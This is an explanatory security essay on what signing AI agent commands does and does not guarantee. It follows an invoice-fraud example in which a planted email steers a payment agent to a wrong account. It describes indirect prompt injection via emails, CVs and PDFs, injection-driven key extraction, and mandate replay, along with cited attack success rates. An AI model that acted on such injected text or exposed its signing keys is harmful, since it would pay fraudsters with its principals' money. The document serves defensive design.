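# What cryptographic signing of AI agent commands does and does not guarantee against manipulation

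## What a signature proves and how an agent turns text into commands

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as payments, file deletions, emails or changes to code, and ordinary software carries them out. An agent acts for a person or organization, known in computer security as the principal. It also takes in a lot of text that the principal didn't write, such as incoming mail, web pages, shared documents and the output of other programs. Some of the people who write that text want the agent to do something its principal did not ask for.

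Developers who want to trust an agent's commands often turn to cryptographic signatures. A signature is a value computed from a message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it against the message. The technique is decades old, and NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the current US federal standard, covers uses from electronic funds transfer to software distribution. But the 2025 AI Agent Index, which *HDP* (2026) cites, found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

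HDP is a protocol that attaches to an agent's actions a signed record of the human delegation behind them. Its designers acknowledge that it does not prevent prompt injection, an attack in which text from an untrusted source changes what a model does, though it does leave evidence for a later audit. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) similarly warns that the signature on a file-deletion tool establishes where the tool came from, but that an attacker can still get an agent to delete the wrong files with it.

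Suppose a bookkeeper asks her company's agent to pay a supplier's invoice of 480 euros to account A. The agent has access to her inbox, where it finds an email from someone other than the supplier, falsely claiming that the supplier has moved to account B. The agent prepares a payment of 480 euros to account B, and its software signs the command. The payment service verifies the signature and pays, without anyone having stolen a key or altered any data.

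Criminals already send similar emails. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The senders emailed financial controllers fake invoices for about $88,000 and used white one-pixel type and special Unicode characters to hide an instruction meant only for an email-reading agent. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar finding by the security company Barracuda. The law on such fraud is unsettled, and RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* discusses who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent into paying.

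### Keys, signatures and forgery

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, set out the vocabulary that cryptographers still use. A signature scheme has three algorithms at its core. Key generation takes a security parameter k, which fixes how long the keys are, and some random bits, and outputs a matching pair: a public key P and a secret key S. Signing takes a message M and the secret key and outputs a signature σ. Verification takes σ, M and P and returns true or false. The verifier never needs S. (With a message authentication code, by contrast, the maker and the checker share one secret.)

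In the RSA scheme, the signer picks two primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with an exponent, 3. The signer also uses the primes to work out a secret exponent, here 7. To sign the message 4, the signer raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. To verify the signature, the recipient cubes it and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The cube of 16 is 4,096, which leaves 4, matching the message. If someone changes the message to 5 in transit, the check fails. Anyone who can factor 33 can find the secret exponent, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

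Goldwasser and colleagues complained that people had called signature schemes "secure" without specifying the attack, and they defined a very demanding test. In an adaptive chosen-message attack, the attacker knows P and may ask the real signer to sign messages M₁, …, Mₙ, choosing each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. The attacker then outputs a message M\* and a signature σ\*, and wins if σ\* verifies for M\* and M\* is not among M₁, …, Mₙ. A scheme is unforgeable under chosen-message attack if no attacker with a feasible amount of computation (polynomial in k) wins with more than negligible probability. A probability is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/p(k) for every polynomial p as k grows.

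The toy scheme fails this test. An attacker asks for signatures on 2 and 4 and receives 29 and 16. Their product is 464, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. That remainder is a valid signature on 8, since 2³ = 8, although the signer never saw the message 8. Goldwasser and colleagues list this weakness of plain RSA, in which multiplying two signatures gives a valid signature on the product of the two messages. NIST requires RSA signers to hash the message first, which reduces it to a fixed-length digest, and the digest of 8 has no useful relation to the digests of 2 and 4.

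The clause excluding M₁, …, Mₙ is the one that matters for agents. Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind someone like a notary, who signs more or less whatever people bring in and wants to know that signing one stranger's document will not help that stranger produce signatures on others. The definition therefore assumes that the signer cooperates with the attacker, and it covers only what the attacker can do beyond that cooperation. They write that getting the real signer to sign the target message is no more a forgery than passing around an authentic handwritten signature.

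In these terms, the fraudster who wrote the email has in effect made one query, M₁ = "pay 480 euros to account B", and the bookkeeper's software has answered it with a genuine signature. The security proof still holds, but it does not cover this loss. The signature scheme still prevents the fraudster from turning that signature into one on a payment of 4,800 euros or a payment to account C. To stop the fraudster from presenting the same signed command twice, the verifier has to add replay checks.

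### From the request to the tool call

So far "the signer" has been a single party who receives a message and signs it. In an agent, several pieces of software stand between the person and the key. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the bookkeeper's agent would follow the same one:

1. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the bookkeeper's request.
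2. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index the model's vocabulary. The model generates further tokens in response.
3. Those tokens amount either to a final message for the user or to a tool call, a structured request to run a function with given arguments. Here the model asks to search the mailbox for the supplier's name.
4. The runtime runs the search, appends the results to the prompt and queries the model again. The fraudulent email is now part of the prompt.
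5. The model emits another tool call: pay, 480 euros, account B.
6. The runtime passes the call to the payment tool. In a scheme that signs commands, it obtains a signature first.

The model only produces text, which the runtime acts on. In a sensible design, the model holds no key. Bolin also notes that in Codex each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, and that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. An email from step 4 therefore stays in the model's prompt at every later step, at least until the runtime condenses the conversation to save space. The signature in step 6 covers the bytes of the final call. Unless the designers add a record of the source, those bytes don't show whether "account B" came from the bookkeeper or from a stranger.

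### One sequence for instructions and data

Nothing guarantees that the model will treat the bookkeeper's words as an order and the email only as information. Developers wrap each piece of the prompt in tags that mark it as system text, user text or tool output, and they train models to give the first two more authority. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same sequence as everything else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. Attackers used to type commands into web forms, and programmers fixed the problem with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets a form field as a command. A language model has no comparable place for such a guarantee, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C calls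 it an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a component that someone without authority tricks into misusing the authority it has.

Telephone networks once had the same problem. Voices and control signals shared a line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Bruce Schneier's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the fix, a redesign called Signaling System 7 that moved the control signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. Nobody has yet found an equivalent separation inside a language model.

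In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how models use the tags. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, placing identical passages in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When applied to injected text, the classifiers identified the role that the text imitated. A passage written like a user's request was represented inside the model much like a real one, even though the tag marked it as tool output.

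*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) introduced the name "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this without access to the agent. The attacker leaves text where the agent is likely to retrieve it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the applicant for interview.

The email about account B is subtler, since it need not contain an order. It contains a false statement that a helpful assistant might well act on. *ROPE* (2026), a proposed defense, separates two kinds of harm that apply here. In the first, the agent makes a call that the user asked for, but the attacker chooses the value of a sensitive argument. In the second, the agent takes an action that nobody asked for, such as forwarding the mailbox to a stranger. The invoice fraud is the first kind, which is harder to spot because the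 bookkeeper expects a payment of 480 euros and one leaves the account.

Such messages are also hard to filter out. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu report that the most effective real-world attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, and that detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. They reproduce a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, a chatty email about restructuring materials, which worked half the time in testing with a particular user request. They also say that in most cases they know of, the model refuses because of its training. OpenAI is describing its own product, but the claim is plausible, and the bookkeeper's agent might just as well have questioned the change of account. A verifier cannot tell from the signature how much care the agent took.

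### Five statements about a signed command

When the payment service finds that the signature verifies, people are inclined to conclude that the bookkeeper authorized the payment. That conclusion runs together at least five statements:

- The bytes of the command are unchanged since the signing.
- The signer used this particular private key.
- The process that asked for the signature had the authority to ask.
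- The principal requested this action.
- The principal understood the action and wanted it.

Verification supports the statements about the bytes and the key only if the signature scheme is unforgeable, the code is correct and the verifier has the right public key. NIST distinguishes verification, the mathematical check, from validation, which adds assurances such as evidence of who owns the key pair. Without that evidence, NIST points out, a forger could generate a new key pair and claim that it belongs to the US President, without breaking any mathematics. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a trusted authority signs a statement that ties a public key to its owner. NIST says the owner may be a person, an organization, a device or a process. An agent's key quite likely belongs to a process, in which case the certificate identifies a piece of software.

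*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents a logic for what can be inferred from a successful signature check. The check yields the formula "K says s", where K is a key and s is a statement or request. Attributing s to a particular party A requires a further premise, "K speaks for A". The two together imply "A says s". Whoever builds the system has to justify the premise, because the logic covers only the inference.

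A signature shows that an authorized process asked for it only if the payment runtime alone can use the key to sign. A leaked copy of the key or a forgotten test script with access to the signing service would break that condition, and the resulting signatures would look the same as the runtime's own.

Showing that the principal requested the action requires a further assumption. The key K signs whatever call the runtime sends it, so if the designer assumes "K speaks for the bookkeeper", the logic derives "the bookkeeper says: pay 480 euros to account B", which is false. Lampson and colleagues better describe such cases as quoting: the runtime says that the bookkeeper says s. They add that this does not mean she said it, since the quoting party "could be mistaken or lying", and an agent deceived by an email is mistaken. They also observe that a person has no direct path to a program, only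 keystrokes, terminals and networks that carry her words. The designer must therefore assume that the process signs only commands that match what the principal entered, and that no one else can write to the channel on which she entered it. Neither can be taken for granted when a model turns her request into the command and the model's prompt includes strangers' emails.

The bookkeeper could sign her own request instead, but that only helps up to a point. Her signature on "pay 480 euros to account A" would prove that this sentence came from her key. The model would still read the email afterwards, and her signature would not cover a call that names account B, because that call is a different string of bytes. Some component has to compare the call with her request and refuse it if they do not match. Signing the incoming text does not solve the problem either. In an example from *ROPE*, a signed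 advertisement has perfect integrity but no authority if the user never asked for it. Payment systems have the same problem. The agent-payment mechanisms that *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) surveys authenticate the parties or tie documents together, but do not examine the merchant's content.

The remaining statement is that the principal understood the action and wanted it. Suppose the bookkeeper opens the email herself, believes it, and types a request to pay 480 euros to account B. She signs the request on her own device, with a key that nobody else can use. She has requested the payment, but she wanted to pay the supplier. We can infer what she wanted from her signature only if we assume that the screen showed her the same amount and account that the key signed, and that she knew whose account it was. Good engineering can secure the display, but to check whose account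 it was, she would have had to telephone the supplier on a number from an old invoice.

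## Listing every signing key and what can cause it to be used

The bookkeeper's company probably has more than one key that can lead to a payment. She may have one on her phone, the agent's runtime may have another, and the server that connects the agent to the bank may have a third. Different people and texts can trigger the use of each key, so a valid signature means more from some keys than from others. Anyone building or judging a signing scheme should start by listing the keys.

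### Making the inventory

It is easiest to work backwards from the services that act on signed commands. Each service accepts certain public keys, and each of those has a private key somewhere. A search that starts from the agent's own machines can miss, say, a key that a contractor created for testing and that the bank still accepts. Shared secrets for message authentication codes belong on the list too, and so do access tokens, which are strings that let the software presenting them act on an account. For every key, record four things:

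1. Where the key is, including backups and copies.
2. Which processes can obtain a signature with it, whether or not anyone meant them to.
3. What those processes read.
4. Whether a person sees the content before the key signs it, and on which screen.

The third item takes the most work because it requires tracing each input back to either a person who entered it or text from outside the company. The company's payment runtime may read only the model's tool calls, but the model writes those calls after reading the inbox, so anyone who can email the company can influence what the runtime signs.

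An entry for that runtime might look like this. The key is in a cloud key-management service. The payment runtime and a leftover nightly test job can both request signatures. The runtime acts on calls from a model that reads the inbox, shared documents and the web. Nobody reviews payments under 1,000 euros. A valid signature on a 480-euro payment is therefore no evidence that the bookkeeper asked for it.

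Entries also go out of date. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a flaw called MCPoison in a programming tool. The tool asked the user to approve a configuration once and then kept trusting it by name, so an attacker could swap in a malicious command afterwards. An inventory that lists processes only by name has the same weakness. Each entry should identify the exact version of the software and be redone when the software changes.

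### Six places where a key can be

The table below assumes that the signature scheme is sound and that the verifier has the right public key.

| Where the key is | What can cause a signature | Strongest conclusion from a valid signature | What injected text could get signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's device with its own display | The person's approval | Someone able to unlock the device approved this content | A false detail that the person does not notice |
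| A provider's server that signs for the user | A request through the user's account | The provider received this request through that account | Anything the agent can request through the account |
| The agent's runtime | A tool call from the model, or other code with access to the key | The runtime, or that other code, had this exact call signed | Any call the runtime accepts, including 480 euros to account B |
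| A gateway or tool server | A request from a client with accepted credentials | The request came from such a client and passed the server's rules | Anything those rules allow |
| A component that imports documents as memory records | The arrival of a document | The component stored this text, and nobody has changed it since | The attacker's own sentence |
| The model's context | Anyone who gets the model to reveal the key | Someone who has the key signed this | Anything, since the attacker can sign without the agent |

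The first row holds only if the agent cannot operate the device. An agent that controls the bookkeeper's phone can press the approval button itself, so the phone counts as part of the runtime here. Even on a separate device, she can review only what the screen shows, and an attacker may be able to make that misleading.

When a provider keeps the key on its server, the user never handles it. An electronic-signature service, for example, might sign any request that arrives through the user's account. If the agent works inside the bookkeeper's logged-in browser session, the service may be unable to tell her clicks from the agent's.

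Agent frameworks commonly keep credentials in the runtime. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "authorization by exposure", because the developer lets the agent act by giving its runtime a reusable secret. The paper distinguishes extraction, in which an attacker obtains the secret, from misuse, in which the attacker gets a service to carry out an operation that the user did not authorize. Extraction is worse, since the attacker can go on acting long after the agent has closed the malicious email. It's also not rare, and the paper cites an audit that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 agent skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do.

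Moving the key from the runtime to a gateway, a server between the agent and outside services, makes the key harder to extract, but it reduces misuse only if the gateway has rules that the bad request would break. A gateway that signs every well-formed payment request would sign the payment to account B.

The importing component is easy to overlook because it doesn't make payments. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and a developer may sign these to protect them from tampering in storage. Suppose the component reads the fraudulent email in October and saves a signed note that says "the supplier has moved to account B". In November the agent retrieves the note with a valid signature from the company's own software, and there may be no record linking it to the email.

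*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) reports an experiment on a related component, a model that extracts requirements from a request and signs them for other agents. Before the extraction, the researchers added a hostile line to the request that withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or told the model to leave it out. A filter compared the extracted quotes with the request, but the request now contained the hostile line. Without the line, the system went ahead unsafely in 7 of 48 runs, whether or not signing was used. With the line, it did so in 18 runs with signing and 20 without. The researchers had predicted that signatures would not help here. They used a small model, Qwen3-8B. A stronger model might ignore the line more often, but signing would not be the reason.

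The last row of the table covers keys exposed by mistake, such as when someone pastes a key into a prompt or leaves it in a file that the agent's tools can open. Sambrook and Sovio describe how an email injection extracted private keys from OpenClaw, a widely deployed agent framework, in under five minutes in early 2026. Once a key leaks, the proof of unforgeability no longer applies, because it assumes that the attacker doesn't have the secret key.

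### Secure hardware and enclaves

The obvious remedy for a leak like OpenClaw's is to put the key where software can't read it. Sambrook and Sovio first consider three weaker options. If the key is in a plain file, any tool that runs with the agent's privileges can read it. A software vault stores the key elsewhere but delivers it to the server's memory when needed, so someone who copies that memory can recover it. Isolated containers reduce the exposure, but a process with enough privileges can still read the key while it is in use.

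A hardware security module, a smart card or the security chip in a laptop removes that opening by generating the private key internally and never releasing it. The runtime opens a session, refers to the key by a number valid only in that session, and sends the bytes to be signed. The chip returns a signature. It has no access to the bookkeeper's request or the email, and it often receives only a digest of the command, which doesn't reveal the payee. The chip can check that the caller has a valid session, but the deceived runtime has one, so the chip signs the payment to account B.

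Sambrook and Sovio, who work on hardware security at Huawei, describe this as moving the attack from "read the key" to "convince the agent to invoke the key". They tested four models that could call such a keystore, and three followed injected instructions at least sometimes. The attacks succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials with those three. This rate excludes the fourth model, which resisted, so it overstates the risk across all four.

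Checks outside the chip brought the rate down to zero. If the operator knows the document in advance, they register its hash before the agent reads anything, and the system refuses to sign any other document. If the agent has yet to write the document, as when it is fixing a bug, no hash exists, so the system asks a person. A second language model also checks whether each request fits the user's instruction, but it was easy to fool. When the substitute file was named "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the model approved the request in all 60 trials.

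An enclave is a protected region of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. It can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. If a company ran the whole agent runtime in an enclave, a verifier could confirm that the genuine runtime had signed the payment. But that runtime still reads the inbox, so the email would enter the enclave as ordinary input and manipulate the model just as it would outside.

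Hardware still helps because it limits the attacker to misusing the key. The fraudster has to get each signature through the company's running agent, where the company can count requests, refuse them or shut the session. Yu and colleagues go further and propose removing the agent's reusable authority altogether. In their protocol, the agent only proposes an operation. The user's device signs a hash of that operation together with a fresh value, and a separate custodian, which holds the secret, carries out only that operation. A deceived agent could still propose account B, so the protocol relies heavily on what the user sees and notices.

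### What happened with code signing

Software publishers, who have signed their programs for decades, have already run into this problem. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* (2025), a blog post by a former Microsoft manager once responsible for the company's code-signing system, describes two attacks aimed at customers of River Financial. Both used a fake "River desktop app" that carried a valid signature from a real software company.

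The first company, Atera, makes software that IT staff use to control computers remotely. Anyone with an email address could sign up for a free trial and receive an installer tied to their own account. Atera's server put the account's identifier into the installer and signed the result with the company's certificate, so Windows correctly reported that Atera had signed the program. An attacker only had to register and send the installer to victims, whose computers would then connect to the attacker's account.

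ConnectWise sells a similar product, ScreenConnect. Its installer kept some settings, including the address of the controlling server, in a part of the file that the signature did not cover. Attackers could therefore replace that address with their own and produce any number of harmful variants, all with the same valid signature. Security teams could not keep up by blocking individual files, and blocking the certificate would also have blocked the company's legitimate customers.

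The post angrily accuses ConnectWise of deliberately copying malware techniques, which the technical facts alone don't establish. But its point about hardware is convincing. Since 2023, industry rules have required publishers to keep code-signing keys in certified hardware, which makes theft harder, but nobody stole a key in either case. The post recommends that companies with automated signing check what enters the process, record who approved each request, and keep hashes of the inputs and signed outputs. An agent's runtime is also an automated signing service, and the same records would let a company find out later which email preceded which payment.

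An inventory should cover both failures. Strangers could choose part of what Atera signed, while ConnectWise's signature left out the part that determined what the program would do. A fifth column listing exactly which bytes each signature covers would reveal the second problem.

### What deployed schemes attest

Web Bot Auth lets automated clients sign the requests they send to websites. It builds on RFC 9421, the internet standard for signing HTTP messages. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a working draft dated September 2026, describes the scheme. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address and includes that address in each request. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature. A successful check shows that someone with a matching private key signed the parts of the request that the signature covers. Meunier and Major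 note that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request.

An agent can comply with the draft by signing little more than the website's host name and the address of its own keys. Until such a signature expires, it would also verify on a request to the same host with a different path, method or body. To protect the body, the agent has to add a digest of it and sign that digest. The draft makes this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, but a signed digest is essential for a payment service that takes the payee and amount from the body.

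Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which Cloudflare worked on with Visa, applies Web Bot Auth to shopping. Agents register their public keys in a directory that Visa hosts, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen). Each signed request carries a nonce and a tag that marks it as browsing or paying. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the introduction to its sample code, promises merchants proof that an agent "has the user's permission to act". But the request signature shows only that an agent Visa has registered marked the request as a payment, so the merchant has to trust the agent's operator that the user gave permission.

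The protocol also includes separate signed objects that identify the consumer and describe the payment. According to Legal Context Protocol, an unrelated project that examines how to integrate with Visa's protocol, the key that signs the request also signs these objects. If so, the objects are the agent operator's statements about the consumer, and an agent deceived by an attacker could produce them too.

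Lohe and Allen also give pseudocode, meant only as an illustration, for an agent that signs its requests. The program loads the private key from its environment settings and takes the destination from the incoming request. If a developer copied it without adding checks, the agent would, like Atera's service, sign a request to whatever address the caller supplies.

An ordinary access token works for anyone who has it. DPoP, which the internet standard RFC 9449 defined in 2023, ties the token to a key pair. With each request, the client signs a short proof containing the HTTP method, the address, the time and a unique identifier, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request. The runtime usually has the key, so it will make a proof for any call the model produces. Yu and colleagues group DPoP tokens with ordinary ones because in both cases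 the agent's side keeps authority it can use repeatedly.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard through which agents call tools. Its 2025 specifications made authorization optional and based it on OAuth, in which a server issues access tokens with limited permissions. A token shows that a client may use a tool, but not that the user wanted a particular call. SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks for a summary of a PDF, and hidden text in the PDF leads the agent to change a customer's email address and reset the password. Every tool accepts the agent's call, and every credential is valid.

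SC Media recommends that the software around the model sign a digest of the user's request together with the operation the user asked for, and that each tool compare this with what it is about to do. This would stop the password reset, because the user asked only for a summary. It might not help the bookkeeper, because if the signed operation is only "pay invoice", a payment to account B matches it. To prevent that payment, the signed record would have to include the account, taken from a source the email could not influence.

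Mistakes are hardest to undo when an agent holds the key to a blockchain wallet. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, points out that whoever can sign controls the assets, and that nobody can reverse a finalized transaction. Losses can also occur without an attacker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents in commerce, notes that an agent may reason correctly about a trade but get the units wrong in the transaction, which it would still sign with its wallet key.

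*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested two Claude models as operators of a wallet, with hidden attacks in six of ten tasks. Both models ignored a fake invoice with the attacker's address, which is close to the bookkeeper's case. But both proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a service that moves assets between blockchains) that the researchers had planted in the documentation. A fixed list of permitted destinations blocked the deposit. A wallet that signed whatever its agent proposed would have made it. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how often such attacks work, but they do show that capable models still fall for some of them.

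### One invoice and three ways to sign

The bookkeeper's company could have her sign her request as a sentence, have the runtime sign the final tool call, or have her device sign the payee's account and the amount. The table compares these options for the invoice, assuming that the email has already deceived the model, which is about to pay 480 euros to account B, and that the payment service has the right public keys. The device has two rows because its result depends on where it gets the account number.

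| Signed content | Whose key | Would a payment to account B verify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay this month's invoices" | The bookkeeper's | Yes | The sentence contains no account number, so account B does not conflict with it |
| The tool call: 480 euros to account B | The runtime's | Yes | The runtime signed exactly this call |
| 480 euros to account A, from the company's supplier records | The bookkeeper's device | No | The account in the command differs from the signed one |
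| 480 euros to account B, from the agent's proposal | The bookkeeper's device | Yes, if she approves it | She signed the false account number |

In the first row, the signature covers only the sentence. The payment service relies on the model to decide whether a payment is one of "this month's invoices", so the same signature could accompany a payment of 4,800 euros to account C. This is the same problem ConnectWise had, but here the data outside the signature is the account number.

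The runtime's signature covers the account number, which might satisfy a company worried mainly about tampering in transit. But the runtime, like Atera's server, signs content that a stranger has helped to choose.

The device gives the best protection only if the bookkeeper signs the account number, since a supplier's name would fit either account, and the payment service refuses any command that differs from what she signed. The device also needs to get the number from a source that the email can't alter. If it only displays the agent's proposal, she sees a familiar supplier, the expected amount and an account number she probably doesn't know by heart. A device that looks up the supplier in the company's records can show her that the number has changed, giving her a reason to call the supplier before she signs.

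## Verifying a signed command and knowing which attacks that stops

Once the bookkeeper has signed, the payment service has to decide whether to pay, and it can't decide from the signature alone. The signature stays mathematically valid after a thief has copied the key, after the payment's deadline has passed, and after the service has already paid once.

### The steps in order

Suppose the bookkeeper's phone signs an order to pay 480 euros to account A. On receiving it, the payment service should:

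1. Parse the message and refuse it unless it is in canonical form, the one permitted way to write those fields as bytes.
2. Look up the public key, and confirm that it may order payments from this company's account and that nobody has revoked it.
3. Check the signature over all the fields.
4. Check that the order names this service as the recipient and payment as the purpose.
5. Check that the order has not expired and does not carry a future date.
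6. Consume the nonce, a value that the service accepts only once.
7. Pay, but only if every earlier step succeeded. If a field is missing, or the service can't reach the list of revoked keys, it refuses.

The table goes through the order field by field.

| Field | Signed value | What an attacker might try | Step that refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Payment | Submitting her signed approval of a price quote as if it were a payment order | 4 |
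| Key | Bookkeeper's phone, key 3 | Signing an order with key 2, from the phone she lost in October | 2 |
| Recipient | The company's payment service | Sending the order to a second service that also accepts her key | 4 |
| Payee | Account A | Changing it to account B | 3 |
| Payee | Account A | Adding a second payee field that names account B | 1 |
| Amount | 480.00 EUR | Changing it to 4,800.00 EUR | 3 |
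| Expiry | 10:05 | Holding the order back until 10:20 | 5 |
| Nonce | 7c1e09 | Sending the unchanged order again at 10:02 | 6 |

If the bookkeeper believed the email and signed an order for account B, it would pass all seven steps.

Signed commands need a canonical form because a command might contain two payee fields. Some parsers keep the first and others the last, so one program might check account A and another pay account B. *MemLineage* (2026) proposes a format for agents' memory records, with an encoding that fixes the order of the fields and how to write each number. It warns that any ambiguity in the encoding would let an attacker produce two different entries with the same signature.

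Revocation is harder to check for agents that run without a network connection. Keyfactor, which sells signing software, says in its guide *What is Prompt Signing?* that a verifier can work entirely offline, but it also recommends checking whether the signer's certificate has been revoked. That check requires a connection or a copy of the revocation list, and a copy goes out of date. If a certificate is revoked in the afternoon, a machine relying on that morning's list will still accept the signer's commands.

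The date check needs to limit how far a record's date can be in the past or the future. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) reports a checker that was supposed to reject old records but accepted one dated 600 seconds in the future, because the record's computed age was negative. An attacker would need a valid signing key to exploit this, but an honest runtime with a fast clock could cause the same error.

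A time limit doesn't replace the nonce either. Keyfactor's *How Prompt Injection Attacks Work* suggests rejecting high-risk instructions that are more than 60 seconds old, but someone who copied the payment order could still present it again 30 seconds later.

The service checks the nonce after the signature because otherwise anyone could block the real order by sending junk with the same nonce first. It must look up and record the nonce in one indivisible operation, or two copies of an order that arrive together could both pass the check. The service should also store the result of each payment. If the connection drops and the agent resends the order, the service can then return the first result instead of paying twice.

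### Executing the bytes that were checked

The payment service should pay using the values it has just verified. The ruby-saml library, widely used for single sign-on, did not guarantee that the data it used was the data it had verified. In single sign-on, an identity server signs a statement of who has logged in, and other services rely on it. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes how ruby-saml read the signature in such a statement with two different parsers. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-25292* (2025), the parsers could build entirely different structures from the same document, which could let an attacker bypass the login. The maintainers fixed this in versions 1.12.4 and 1.18.0.

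PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* describes another attack on this kind of login. The attacker takes some other document that the identity server has signed and exploits flaws in the verifier to make it accept the attacker's own statement as the signed one.

A payment service would make a similar mistake if one component verified the order and another parsed the original message again before paying. The verifier should pass on the fields it checked, and the component that pays should accept orders only from the verifier. Any data the order refers to also needs protection. If the order is "pay the account in supplier record 12", someone can edit that record after the order is signed, so the signed order needs to include the account number or a hash of the record.

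### Replay in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) found that the first version of the specification, 0.1, covered signatures and expiry dates but did not require verifiers to reject a mandate that had already been accepted. It also did not require a check that the mandate had reached the intended merchant when several merchants shared a payment endpoint.

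Neither gap needs a sophisticated attacker. An agent that gets no reply may retry and pay twice. Someone with access to debugging logs could copy a mandate and present it before it expires.

Lan and colleagues proposed a verifier between the agent and the merchant. It first checks the signature and the age of the mandate. Then it computes a hash of the circumstances in which the mandate has arrived:

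H = SHA256(task ∥ agent ∥ merchant ∥ scope)

Here ∥ means joining the values together. The verifier compares H with a hash inside the signed mandate and refuses if they differ. Finally, it records the nonce in a shared registry in one indivisible operation.

In simulations, the nonce check alone stopped a second use of a mandate at the same merchant, but not the diversion of an unused mandate to a different merchant, because its nonce was still fresh. The hash check alone stopped the diversion but not the second use. Together they stopped every simulated attack, while the baseline stopped none. The baseline deliberately omitted both checks, so this result confirms their logic but provides little evidence of how often such attacks happen.

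Verification added little delay, averaging about 3.7 milliseconds at 10,000 requests per second. The signature check took 2.5 milliseconds, the registry 1.0 and the hash comparison 0.2. Protection against replay and diversion therefore added about 1.2 milliseconds to the signature check, which any signed scheme needs. The registry needed about 12 megabytes at its peak. These figures come from a Python prototype connected to a mock merchant, and a registry spread over several data centers would probably be slower.

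Anyone copying the design should fix two details. If a programmer simply joins the values end to end, agent "a1" with merchant "23" gives the same hash as agent "a12" with merchant "3", so the encoding must mark where each value ends. The published pseudocode also has the date problem that Leong found. It accepts mandates dated in the future, and someone could reuse such a mandate after the registry deletes its nonce, which happens after a set time.

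*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026, added defenses against replay. Neither those defenses nor the verifier deals with a deceived agent. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still manipulate a legitimate agent into obtaining a valid mandate and using it for the wrong purpose.

### Signatures compared with MACs

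A message authentication code (MAC) can replace the signature in nearly all of these steps. The sender computes a tag t = MAC(k, m) from a shared key k and the message m, and the recipient recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. This detects tampering as well as a signature does. *Signed but Not Safe* ran its main experiments with a MAC, and rechecking the same messages with Ed25519, a common signature scheme, produced identical verdicts in every case.

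The difference appears when the company denies having ordered the payment to account B and the bank produces the order with a valid MAC. An arbitrator can't check the tag without the secret key, and even with the key can't tell which of them made the tag, because both have the key. An arbitrator can check a signature with only the company's public key, and the bank could not have produced the signature itself. But as Aviv and colleagues point out, the signature would prove only that someone used the company's private key.

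Every program that can check a MAC can also create one, so each belongs in the inventory of signing keys. If ten tools check the agent's commands with one shared key, an attacker who breaks into any of them can forge commands that the other nine will accept. If the tools check signatures instead, they need only the public key, which can't create signatures. A MAC is still a reasonable choice when one company runs both ends and expects no outside party to examine the records, for instance to protect an agent's stored notes.

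### Signing what the agent reads

Verifying the final command doesn't stop the fraudulent email from influencing it, so some designers sign the agent's inputs as well. The table lists the main candidates.

| What the company signs or checks | What a signature catches | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Someone edits the standing instructions after approval | Bad instructions, and everything the agent reads later |
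| Memory records | Someone without the key adds or alters a record | A record that an authorized component made from a malicious email |
| Tool descriptions | A tool's description changes after approval | Harmful code from the tool's real publisher |
| Messages between agents | A relay alters a message | A sender that an attacker has already deceived |
| Tool results | Someone impersonates the tool | Real results that contain a stranger's text |

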